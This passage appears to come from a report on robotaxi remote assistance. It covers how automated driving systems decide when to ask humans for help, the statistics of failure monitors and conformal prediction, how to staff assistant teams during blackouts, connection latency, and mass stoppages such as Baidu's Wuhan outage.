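Components of the ADS can also give conflicting results. The stored map may show an open lane where the sensors detect cones, or the camera may detect an object that the laser scanner does not. Such a conflict is a good reason to ask for assistance because it can reveal an error that neither component has flagged as uncertain. No conflict appears if both components make the same mistake, which is likely when they were trained on the same recordings.

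Finally, engineers can train a separate model to predict failure. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) does this for a robot arm in a toy kitchen. It uses a small network to predict whether the robot needs help, based on how the robot's uncertainty changes during an action. The network caught 78% of the steps that needed help when an expert had labelled every step of the training runs, but 19% when it learned only from whether each run had succeeded.

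In a live test, the network trained on step labels called for help in 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% of steps in successful ones. An operator could train a similar model on past requests and stoppages, but experts would have to label many individual moments, and they may disagree about which ones needed help.

### Misses and false alarms in driving

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks a car's planned path before the car follows it. The monitor draws the path on the front camera image, and a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, classifies the path as safe or unsafe. The tests took place in a driving simulator, and a path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision. The test scenes, none of which had appeared in the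 calibration data, involved walls, hard braking and pedestrians on the road.

Two models, Qwen and Cosmos, flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe cases when the researchers used their answers directly. After calibration, they flagged 89.6% and 88.4%, but false alarms also rose, from 0.3% and 1.9% of the safe cases to 51.8% and 44.5%.

About 16% of the test cases were unsafe, far more than on a real road. Suppose only one planned path in 10,000 on a real road would lead to a collision. With the rates for Cosmos, the probability of a collision would rise from 0.01% to about 0.02% after an alarm from the calibrated monitor, and to about 0.2% after one from the uncalibrated monitor. With the invented costs above, only the uncalibrated monitor's alarm would justify a request, but that monitor misses six out of ten collisions. Neither version is good enough to decide alone when a robotaxi should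 ask for assistance.

A monitor that checks many times a second can also cut false alarms by ignoring brief ones. *LSRE* (2025) reports that filtering the output over time reduced false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% of video frames in 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving. At ten frames a second, about six frames a minute would still contain false alarms. Filtering can also delay real warnings, and a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 15 metres during a half-second delay.

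*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports that its trigger, designed to act before a car commits to a manoeuvre, fired falsely twice in 5.86 minutes of ordinary city driving, or 0.34 times a minute. If each false trigger became a request, 1,000 cars on the road would send about 20,000 requests an hour. Seventy remote assistants, roughly the number Waymo has on duty, would each receive a request every 12 seconds. Two events are too few for a reliable rate, but even a tenth as many requests would be a heavy load.

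A stricter limit on false alarms means more misses. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 162 hours of real driving in cars that steer and brake themselves while a person supervises to test how well models predict that the driver will take back control. At one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28% of these takeovers, mostly by detecting that the driver's hands or feet were already moving. When the researchers removed those signals and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted, no model caught more than 2%.

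Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to any mistake by the car, so these results don't measure how well an ADS can predict its own errors. But they show that a predictor can easily look better than it is by detecting a response that has already begun. A model trained on remote assistance records could have the same flaw if it learned to recognise cars that had already stopped.

### Why confidence fails in new scenes

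A network learns its confidence from the same data as its decisions. A network that has to divide 100% between "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" must assign an unfamiliar object to one of them, and nothing ensures that it divides the total evenly. It can also be confidently wrong about a closed lane that resembles the thousands of open ones it learned from. The ADS then estimates p to be lowest when its true value is highest.

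When Karli and colleagues moved objects in the toy kitchen and added new ones, their predictor caught 43% of the steps that needed help, down from 78%. In *Gating Before Commitment*, unfamiliar driving instead raised false triggers, from 0.34 a minute in the city to 7.5 on highways outside the system's intended domain. The two tests sampled the data at different speeds, so these rates are only roughly comparable. New conditions can therefore make a vehicle ask for help too rarely or too often, and an operator cannot correct for them simply by lowering the threshold.

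More varied training helped Karli and colleagues' predictor when they applied it to simulated tasks from a different collection. It caught 39% of the failed runs when trained only on the original kitchen setup, and 72% when trained on the rearranged kitchens as well. That is encouraging for an operator with records from many cities, but the operator still needs to have recorded something that resembles the next problem.

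A vehicle also needs a reasonable way to act on its doubt, because a good estimate of p would be little use to a car that keeps driving anyway. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven recent driving models on unfamiliar simulated scenes and found that the models relied on shortcuts from their training and lacked fallback behaviour. According to *BLUE* (2026), one of the behaviours tested is stopping for a completely blocked road. These are research models, not commercial robotaxi software.

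### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a decision about when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

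The language model lists possible next actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each option. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 scenarios and label the correct action in each. They score every scenario as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so a high score means the model had low confidence in that action.

Suppose the robot should succeed 85% of the time. The researchers sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest and use the 341st as the cut-off, because 401 × 0.85, rounded up, is 341. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.3. When its confidence is 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it keeps both actions and asks for help. When the values are 0.8 and 0.1, it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts. In practice, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter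 cut-off to allow for an unlucky choice of the 400 scenarios.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341 ÷ 401, just over 85%, and in those cases the robot keeps the correct action on its list. It then either takes that action or asks a person, who picks it from the list.

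This works even if the model's confidence is badly wrong. The guarantee covers success but doesn't limit the number of requests, and a robot with a worse model asks for help more often. With the same 85% target, the robot asked for help in 67% of kitchen tasks with one language model and 86% with another. Overall, the method needed 10 to 24% less help than the alternatives the researchers tried. But in a sorting task with real objects and a 75% target, the robot asked in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help.

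Driving also needs much lower error rates, which require more data. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 labelled scenarios, and 1 in a million takes at least 999,999. With fewer, no finite cut-off can guarantee the rate, so the vehicle would keep every action as an option and ask for help every time.

A trip also contains many decisions. If each one had an independent 90% chance of keeping the correct action, a trip with ten decisions would have only a 35% chance of keeping it throughout. Ren and colleagues avoid this by scoring a whole plan by its weakest step. Feliren and colleagues extend the idea to routes of varying length, for software that follows written directions through buildings. Their system asks when the number of remaining actions exceeds a limit. Lowering the limit had these effects in one simulation:

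| Ask rate | Routes completed | Extra routes completed per extra point of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% | |
| 6.4% | 76.9% | 0.9 points |
| 32.3% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
| 68.7% | 98.8% | 0.2 points |

The early requests help the most, as the cost rule predicts if the software asks first where its choice is most doubtful. The simulated helper knew the whole building and never made a mistake, so q was zero. With real assistants, the last requests in the table could well do more harm than good.

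### Why edge cases strain the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that a new situation could just as well have been one of the calibration examples, an assumption called exchangeability. This is reasonable for another ordinary row of cones, but the calibration data may contain nothing like an edge case.

An average can hide failures in edge cases even when the data include a few of them. Suppose edge cases make up 1% of scenes, and the system keeps the correct action in 96% of ordinary scenes but in none of the edge cases. Its overall rate is 0.99 × 96%, or just over 95%, so it still meets a 95% guarantee.

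Marques and colleagues partly address this problem by calculating separate cut-offs for safe and unsafe paths. When they used one cut-off for both, their monitor caught only 70.9% and 66.7% of the unsafe cases, instead of nearly 90%. But they calibrated with more than 3,000 unsafe examples, and an operator has none for a hazard its fleet has never met. They also note that no method can guarantee a success rate for each individual scene from limited data without further assumptions.

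Feliren and colleagues tested what happens when the surroundings change. When they drew calibration and test routes at random from the same pool, the success rate for whole routes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, only one of six combinations of software and dataset reached the target. The equivalent for a robotaxi company would be calibrating in Phoenix and driving in Atlanta. The average over single steps still met its own target in the new buildings, so an operator checking only that average would have missed the problem.

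Conditions also change within one city as sensors age or the seasons change. *Foundational World Models* recommends adjusting the thresholds during long deployments. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a form of conformal prediction that stays valid if new conditions differ from the old ones by no more than a set amount. Someone has to choose that amount in advance, and a larger one generally makes the vehicle ask more often. A blackout or a flood may still change conditions by more than the chosen amount.

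Ren and colleagues state two further conditions. The person must help correctly, which the assistant in Austin did not, and the description given to the language model must include everything relevant in the scene. A car that never recognised a freeway closure would not meet the second condition. Driving on might then be its only plausible action, in which case it would not ask.

An operator can collect thousands of labelled examples of familiar kinds of doubt, such as which lane a set of cones closes, and conformal prediction is a sensible way to set the threshold for asking for help in these cases. The operator still needs outside warnings, such as forecasts and lists of roadworks, for hazards it has not yet encountered.

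### What a falling request rate means

An operator can reduce requests for assistance by improving the ADS, dropping confirmation checks, keeping cars away from places that are hard to drive in, or raising the threshold for asking. All of these except improving the ADS make the cars less cautious or limit where they can go.

An invented fleet shows the difference. It makes a million decisions, of which 10,000 have a 1% chance of error, 40,000 have a 0.2% chance and the rest have a 0.01% chance. With q at 0.001 and a threshold of 0.0011, the cars ask about the first 50,000. Each of the changes below stops the 40,000 requests about decisions with a 0.2% chance of error:

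| Change | Decisions | Requests | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 145 |
| Better driving cuts the 0.2% risk to 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 109 |
| Higher threshold, or no checks on these decisions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 185 |
| Avoiding the places where these decisions arise | 960,000 | 10,000 | 105 |

Requests fall by 80% whether the cars drive better, merely ask less, or avoid hard places. Better driving reduces errors by a quarter, while merely asking less increases them by more than a quarter. Avoiding hard places also reduces errors, but people there lose the service.

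A less cautious policy can still be the better choice. With W at 20 and E at 10,000, raising the threshold reduces the total cost from 2.45 million to 2.05 million, because the shorter waits outweigh the 40 extra errors. With W at 1, the original policy has the lower total cost. An operator could therefore raise the threshold during a jam and lower it afterwards.

The rate per mile can also change because the cars drive on different roads. Suppose they send one request every 10 miles in a city and one every 100 miles on freeways. If a fleet that drove only in the city moves half its mileage to freeways, its rate falls by 45%, even though the cars drive no better. The rate would rise again if the cars stopped using freeways, as Waymo's cars did in May 2026.

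A falling request rate can be a bad sign if a software update makes the ADS more confident without making it more accurate. The ADS also makes fewer requests when it fails to recognise situations that call for one, so a rising rate may be a good sign after an operator adds a check for school buses or trains its cars to detect floods.

Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially, which could be due to better driving, fewer checks or easier roads. To tell which, an outsider would need the rate for each type of request and road, and the number of errors and stoppages over the same miles.

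The operator could run a more direct test by replaying the same recorded scenes with the old and new software. If the new software asks for help less often and also makes fewer mistakes, it has improved on those scenes. *Fail2Drive* similarly compares pairs of routes with the same road layout, traffic and destination, so that any difference in driving comes from the one thing the researchers changed.

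## Keeping enough people and a working connection available

The threshold for asking determines how many requests a fleet sends, and each request needs a free assistant and a working connection. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. That count includes the Event Response Team, so fewer than that were available for ordinary questions.

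Cruise told CNBC in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Remote driving needs far more people because it occupies a person for the whole drive. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that one person for every two trucks kept the average wait below 20 minutes.

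### What the staff numbers reveal

A ratio of one to 43 could be more than enough or barely enough, depending on how often the cars ask for help. All seven companies refused to give Senator Markey that figure.

The most detailed public figures are from Cruise, which no longer operates. In 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that remote assistants helped the cars 2 to 4% of the time in complex urban areas, Gizmodo reported. The company said that a car started a remote assistance session every four to five miles. According to Newsio (2023), Vogt said that the cars resolved many sessions before anyone looked and that many others were confirmations that took seconds.

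If Cruise's cars averaged 10 miles per hour, they started a session about every 27 minutes. Sessions taking up 2 to 4% of that time would have lasted 32 to 65 seconds each. With 15 to 20 cars for each assistant, sessions would have filled 30 to 80% of the assistant's time, or less, since some ended before anyone looked. Vogt saw little financial benefit in reducing this further. That is reasonable for an average day, but an average is little help in estimating how many people an operator needs during a blackout.

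Waymo's staff numbers are consistent with a similar rate. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, so there were about 10.6 seconds of staff time per mile. If each answer took 30 seconds, the staff could handle a request every 2.8 miles, and a request every 4.5 miles would keep them busy about 63% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, but it can't be determined from the size of the team.

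### Overseas staff and driving licences

Markey's office found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad. These overseas assistants make up half of its remote assistance workforce, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The other companies' assistants all hold American licences, except for a few at Motional who could not get one because of a physical disability.

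Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because traffic rules differ, and that foreign laws may govern the data and its security. Differences in traffic rules matter more for questions about what the law allows than for questions about what is visible. Assistants based in the US also make mistakes, and the one who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus worked in Michigan. Error rates for each centre would be better evidence than licence type, but the Senate report doesn't include any.

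Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, agrees that cross-border work makes accountability and oversight harder. But in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, Miller (2026) considers remote assistants necessary infrastructure and sees no embarrassment in using them. He faults the industry for keeping quiet about them and regulators for failing to plan for them.

### A queue in an ordinary hour and in a blackout

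The following example uses Waymo's fleet and staff numbers from February 2026, but all the rates are assumed. In an ordinary hour, each of the 3,000 vehicles sends one request that takes 30 seconds to answer. That is 25 hours of work, so on average 25 of the 70 assistants are busy.

Then the power fails in one city. Each of the 800 vehicles there meets a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation half the time, which makes 12,000 requests an hour. The other 2,200 vehicles still send one each, for a total of 14,200. Seventy people who each answer 120 requests an hour can handle only 8,400. The table compares this with cars that ask at one dark signal in ten:

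| Situation | Requests an hour | Seconds per answer | People needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 3,000 | 30 | 25 |
| Blackout, asking half the time | 14,200 | 30 | 119 |
| Blackout, asking one time in ten | 4,600 | 30 | 39 |
| Blackout, asking one time in ten, slower answers | 4,600 | 60 | 77 |

Having the vehicles ask for help less often saves as much work as 80 extra people could do. On average, about 38 assistants are then busy, which a team of 70 can handle easily. But if each answer takes a minute, 70 people are again too few. Answers could easily slow down in a real blackout, because the streets are dark and crowded and the assistants have to look more carefully.

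The example is much more severe than San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. It assumes 24,000 encounters with dark signals an hour, whereas Waymo reported just over 7,000 successful crossings for the whole day. If half of those crossings took place within two hours and each needed one request, assistants would receive 1,750 requests an hour. With 25 assistants busy elsewhere, the other 45 would fall behind only if answers took more than about 93 seconds on average.

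Thirty-second checks at those crossings therefore don't explain the real backlog. Answers may have taken much longer, or cars may have asked several times at the same signal. Waymo may also have had fewer people on duty in December, or too few with the certificate for that type of request. Each cause would need a different remedy, and hiring people without the right certificate would not fix the last one.

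### Why the backlog stops growing

With 14,200 requests an hour and a capacity of 8,400, the backlog at first grows by 5,800 an hour. It cannot keep growing at that rate or exceed the number of cars, because a car waiting at one dark signal does not reach the next one. As more cars wait, fewer new requests arrive, until the assistants can keep up.

In the example, a car in the blackout area drives for four minutes on average between requests. Other cars drive for 60. If T is the number of minutes from sending a request to receiving an answer, the flow of requests matches the staff's capacity when

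800 × 60 ÷ (4 + T) + 2,200 × 60 ÷ (60 + T) = 8,400

This gives a T of about 3.6 minutes. At any moment, about 380 of the 800 cars in the blackout area have an unanswered request, as do about 125 cars in other cities. The backlog is limited only because nearly half the cars in the blackout area are standing at junctions. It reaches most of this size within about 15 minutes, so the operator has little time to react.

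### Sharing one team

Call centres use a standard formula, Erlang C, to decide how many people they need. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operation. If A is the average number of people busy and N is the number on duty, the probability that a new request has to wait is

P = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

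The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that N is larger than A. For fewer than one request in 100 to wait, a workload of 5 needs 12 people, a workload of 25 needs 39, and a workload of 50 needs 68. Five cities with a workload of 5 each would need 60 people in separate teams but only 39 in a shared one, because the cities are rarely all busy at once. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) also assumes a central team, with one queue instead of many.

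That study uses a related formula for a system with no queue, where a request is lost if everyone is busy. This better fits a car approaching a closed freeway lane, where an answer is useful only if it comes immediately. With a workload of 25, an operator would need 41 people to lose fewer than one request in 1,000.

When one team serves several cities, a blackout in one of them makes cars in the others wait too. The operator could set aside 30 of the 70 assistants for the 2,200 cars elsewhere, so that fewer than one in 100 of their requests would have to wait. The remaining 40 would serve the blackout area, where cars would wait 6 minutes for an answer instead of 3.6, and about 480 cars would be waiting at any moment. The choice depends on whether delays elsewhere are more dangerous than extra stopped cars in a city already without traffic signals.

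### Requests that arrive together

Erlang C underestimates the staff an operator needs when one event causes many requests. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied a system in which software simulates many possible futures for a car that needs assistance and sends each one to a different person, so that answers are ready before the car needs them. A single car can create hundreds of tasks at once. Robotaxi companies do not describe working this way, but the same mathematics applies when hundreds of cars send one request each.

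The number of people needed grows more slowly than the number of separate events. In the study's projection for peak traffic, Los Angeles has 2.1 times the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many people. But doubling the number of tasks per event doubles the number of people needed, because all the tasks arrive before anyone can finish the first one.

Requests that arrive in groups require more staff than the same total workload arriving singly. For groups of n simultaneous requests, the variance of the number of people needed at once is the average workload multiplied by (n + 1) ÷ 2. With an average of 25 people busy and requests arriving singly, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. A team of about 40 (25 + 3.09 × 5) would have roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being fully occupied. If requests arrive in groups of ten, the standard deviation is 11.7,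 and the same target requires about 61 people. Daw and colleagues warn that this approximation becomes less reliable when events are rare. They also show that treating groups as a higher rate of single requests always leads to too few staff.

The absolute numbers in these models are less useful. Goodall estimates that 19,072 people working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, if each automated vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, calculate that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers if 10% of vehicles were driverless. Waymo's ratio is far lower, at 43 cars per assistant.

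Part of the gap may come from the data. Goodall and Daw's team took their rates from California's disengagement reports, which cover test cars with a person on board. In 2018, Cruise reported a disengagement every 5,205 miles. In 2023, its driverless cars started a remote session every four to five miles, about a thousand times as often. Many of those sessions were quick checks that would never have counted as disengagements, but they still used staff time.

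Goodall's comparison of an ordinary day with a citywide emergency is less sensitive to this problem. He estimates that about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If all of them were automated and needed help at once, they would outnumber his entire national workforce by more than seven to one.

### A reserve that can start within minutes

An operator could keep enough people on duty for the worst case, but in the example more than 90 of the 119 would have nothing to do in an ordinary hour. It could also call people in from home, but they would arrive after the backlog had reached nearly its full size. It would be better to have certified people at their desks doing work that can wait, such as labelling recordings. The operator would have to test how quickly they can switch to remote assistance, because people who are only listed as reserves on a rota may not be ready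 when the signals fail.

After the blackout, Missy Cummings called for mandatory backup remote operations. She and Koopman told Reuters that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. A size threshold makes sense because a blackout can affect every car in a city at once. But the permit should also depend on how many cars share a city and how often they ask for help. A thousand cars spread over ten cities are less likely to need help at the same time than a thousand in San Francisco.

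### Which request to answer first

If remote assistants answer requests in the order they arrive during a backlog, a request from a car blocking an ambulance can wait behind dozens of routine checks. Triage means ranking requests by urgency instead. A car on a railway crossing or in a live freeway lane should come before one parked at the kerb, and a question about a dirty cabin can wait until the emergency is over.

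When one assistant has several requests, the best order depends on how long each will take as well as how urgent it is. Total harm is smallest when the assistant divides each request's harm per minute by the minutes it will take, and works from the highest result to the lowest. Suppose a car blocking an ambulance causes 20 units of harm a minute and takes four minutes to move, while a car stopped across a junction causes 4 units a minute and takes half a minute. The results are 5 and 8, so the car at the junction comes first, for a total harm of 92 units instead of 98. If delaying the ambulance causes 100 units a minute, the result rises to 25 and the car blocking it comes first.

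The operator has to choose these weights before an emergency. A blocked ambulance should get great weight. Low-priority requests should gain priority as they wait, or a passenger in a parked car might never get an answer.

The software also has to identify which car is in the way. A car may report a dark signal but not the fire engine behind it, so a dispatcher's call to the company about the fire engine should raise that car's priority. When several robotaxis are stopped in a line, the assistant should answer the one in front first. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes software that identifies the cars likely to need a person's attention and explains their planned behaviour from short data messages. This could give an assistant an overview of hundreds of cars, but the list would still need to be ranked by danger.

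Assistants' skills also limit how requests can be triaged. Waymo's Event Response Team, which coordinates with firefighters, works only in the United States, so the company cannot simply pass that work to its assistants in the Philippines when the team is overloaded.

### When requests become rare

Better driving software reduces requests, which gives assistants less practice. In the ordinary hour of the example, each of the 70 assistants receives a request about every 84 seconds, or 343 in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 10,000 concerns a stopped school bus, an assistant working five shifts a week sees one about every six weeks. If all requests fell to a tenth of their current number, the same assistant would wait 14 minutes between requests and more than a year between those about school buses.

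Attention drifts more easily during long waits, and unusual scenes are harder to recognise without regular practice. There is little direct evidence on how much this affects remote assistants. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways of guiding automated vehicles through roadworks, found that people could handle several requests at once within certain limits. But its participants were alert and rested, so the results are weak evidence of how someone would perform near the end of a quiet night shift.

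An operator could avoid long waits between requests by employing fewer assistants. If requests fell to a tenth, the average workload would drop to 2.5 and eight assistants would be enough for an ordinary hour. They would stay reasonably busy, but only eight would be available in a blackout, instead of 70. The number of questions about dark signals might not fall, because it depends on how many cars are in the city and when they have to ask for confirmation.

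Keeping the larger team and giving it practice would be safer. The operator could mix recorded scenes, such as school buses, floods and officers directing traffic, into each assistant's work, using scenes with known answers. Assistants would see rare situations more often, and the operator could measure how often they answer wrongly. The practice scenes would have to stop as soon as real requests started to queue.

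### Delays in the connection

An assistant also needs a current picture of the street. Markey's office asked about latency, the time data takes to travel between the vehicle and the control centre. Waymo reported a median of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Nuro 200. Motional's data took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

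The slower overseas connection adds 0.2 seconds to a full exchange. A car at 25 miles per hour travels about 2.2 metres in that time. Markey's office treats the delay as a safety risk, but it is small for most questions, since an assistant takes much longer to look at the scene. The delay matters more if the answer depends on something that changes quickly, such as a gap in traffic, though the ADS should judge the gap itself.

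The slowest connections are a greater concern than the typical ones. May Mobility reported a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds and Zoox reported 333, while Waymo published only medians, which don't show how slow its connections can get. Markey's office notes that no federal standard or research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. An operator could still timestamp every picture and answer, and have the vehicle discard any answer based on a picture that is too old.

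### Fleets that stop together

In 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach. Tandon and colleagues report that the cars stood close together in traffic lanes and could not clear the road. The researchers classify the case as a control failure but do not say what caused it. They recommend that disabled cars pull over to a safe place before stopping. Ten cars are unlikely to have had separate driving problems at once, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as the software, the company's servers or the mobile network.

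A much larger stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the streets, some on overpasses and elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police received the first calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

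One passenger, Lu, was stuck for nearly two hours in the middle of the Third Ring Road while large lorries sped past on both sides. He filmed the car's rear screen as it repeatedly cut off his calls for help, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He eventually reached customer service by telephone. The police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended.

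Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them. Miller writes that Apollo Go's remote staff, unlike Waymo's, can drive its cars directly. Passengers still waited for up to two hours. If the connection had failed, remote staff could not have driven or advised the cars. Even with a working connection, the company would have needed more than 100 remote drivers to move all the cars at once.

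China then stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles and halted expansion by self-driving companies, while local governments had to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. That was severe for companies whose cars had not stopped, though any operator could have a fault that affects its whole fleet.

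### Remote help only where the car can stop by itself

Several companies told Markey that their vehicles enter a minimal risk condition if they cannot reach an assistant in time. His office points out that this assumes the vehicle can enter that condition without help. The assumption is weakest when an assistant has guided the vehicle into a place its automated driving system (ADS) was not designed for.

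Brettin and colleagues propose that a company should allow remote assistance or remote driving only where the vehicle could still reach an adequate minimal risk condition if the connection failed. They call the area and conditions that meet this test the teleoperation ODD. It can be larger than the automated driving system's ODD, but it still has limits.

The rule does not require a perfect connection, which Brettin's team considers almost impossible to guarantee. A manufacturer can fit a car with several modems, but it doesn't control the mobile masts or how many other people are using them. Other researchers have suggested planning routes only through areas with good reception, or keeping a corridor ahead of the car clear so that it can brake. Brettin's team accepts that mapping reception makes interruptions less frequent, but the car must still be able to respond when one occurs.

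At a building site outside the ODD, the only backup under the current approach is the ADS, which requested help because it could not handle the site. The proposal would require the car to have a separate system designed only to find a suitable place and stop. If that system could not work among trenches and construction workers, the assistant would have to reroute the car.

The rule would change nothing for many ordinary requests. For example, if an assistant only has to say which lane a row of cones closes and the car is still within its ODD, the ADS can stop safely without a connection. The rule matters most for building sites, floods and other places where companies might use remote help to go beyond what their software can do.

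Existing rules do not settle how the stopping function should be designed. A British standard, BSI Flex 1886, requires enough self-driving ability on board for a safe stop when the connection fails, and states that braking in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. Germany's ordinance on remote driving also requires an emergency stopping function, without specifying how it should work. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, makes the stopping function part of the ADS, whereas Brettin's team favors a separate system.

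The main difficulty is that the separate system must work in the places that are too hard for the ADS. Stopping is simpler than driving through, but the system still has to detect workers, barriers and traffic approaching from behind. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge this, and that a car could leave the permitted area without detecting that it had. They suggest that exceptions may be justified when someone is in immediate danger or during a natural disaster. The car that could not leave the fire at Redwood City might have qualified for an exception, since waiting there could have been more dangerous than moving without a reliable way to stop.

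A car that loses contact also needs a safe place to stop. On an elevated road without a shoulder, the safest place may be beyond the next exit. The car can get there only if the software it needs runs on board and does not depend on the company's servers.
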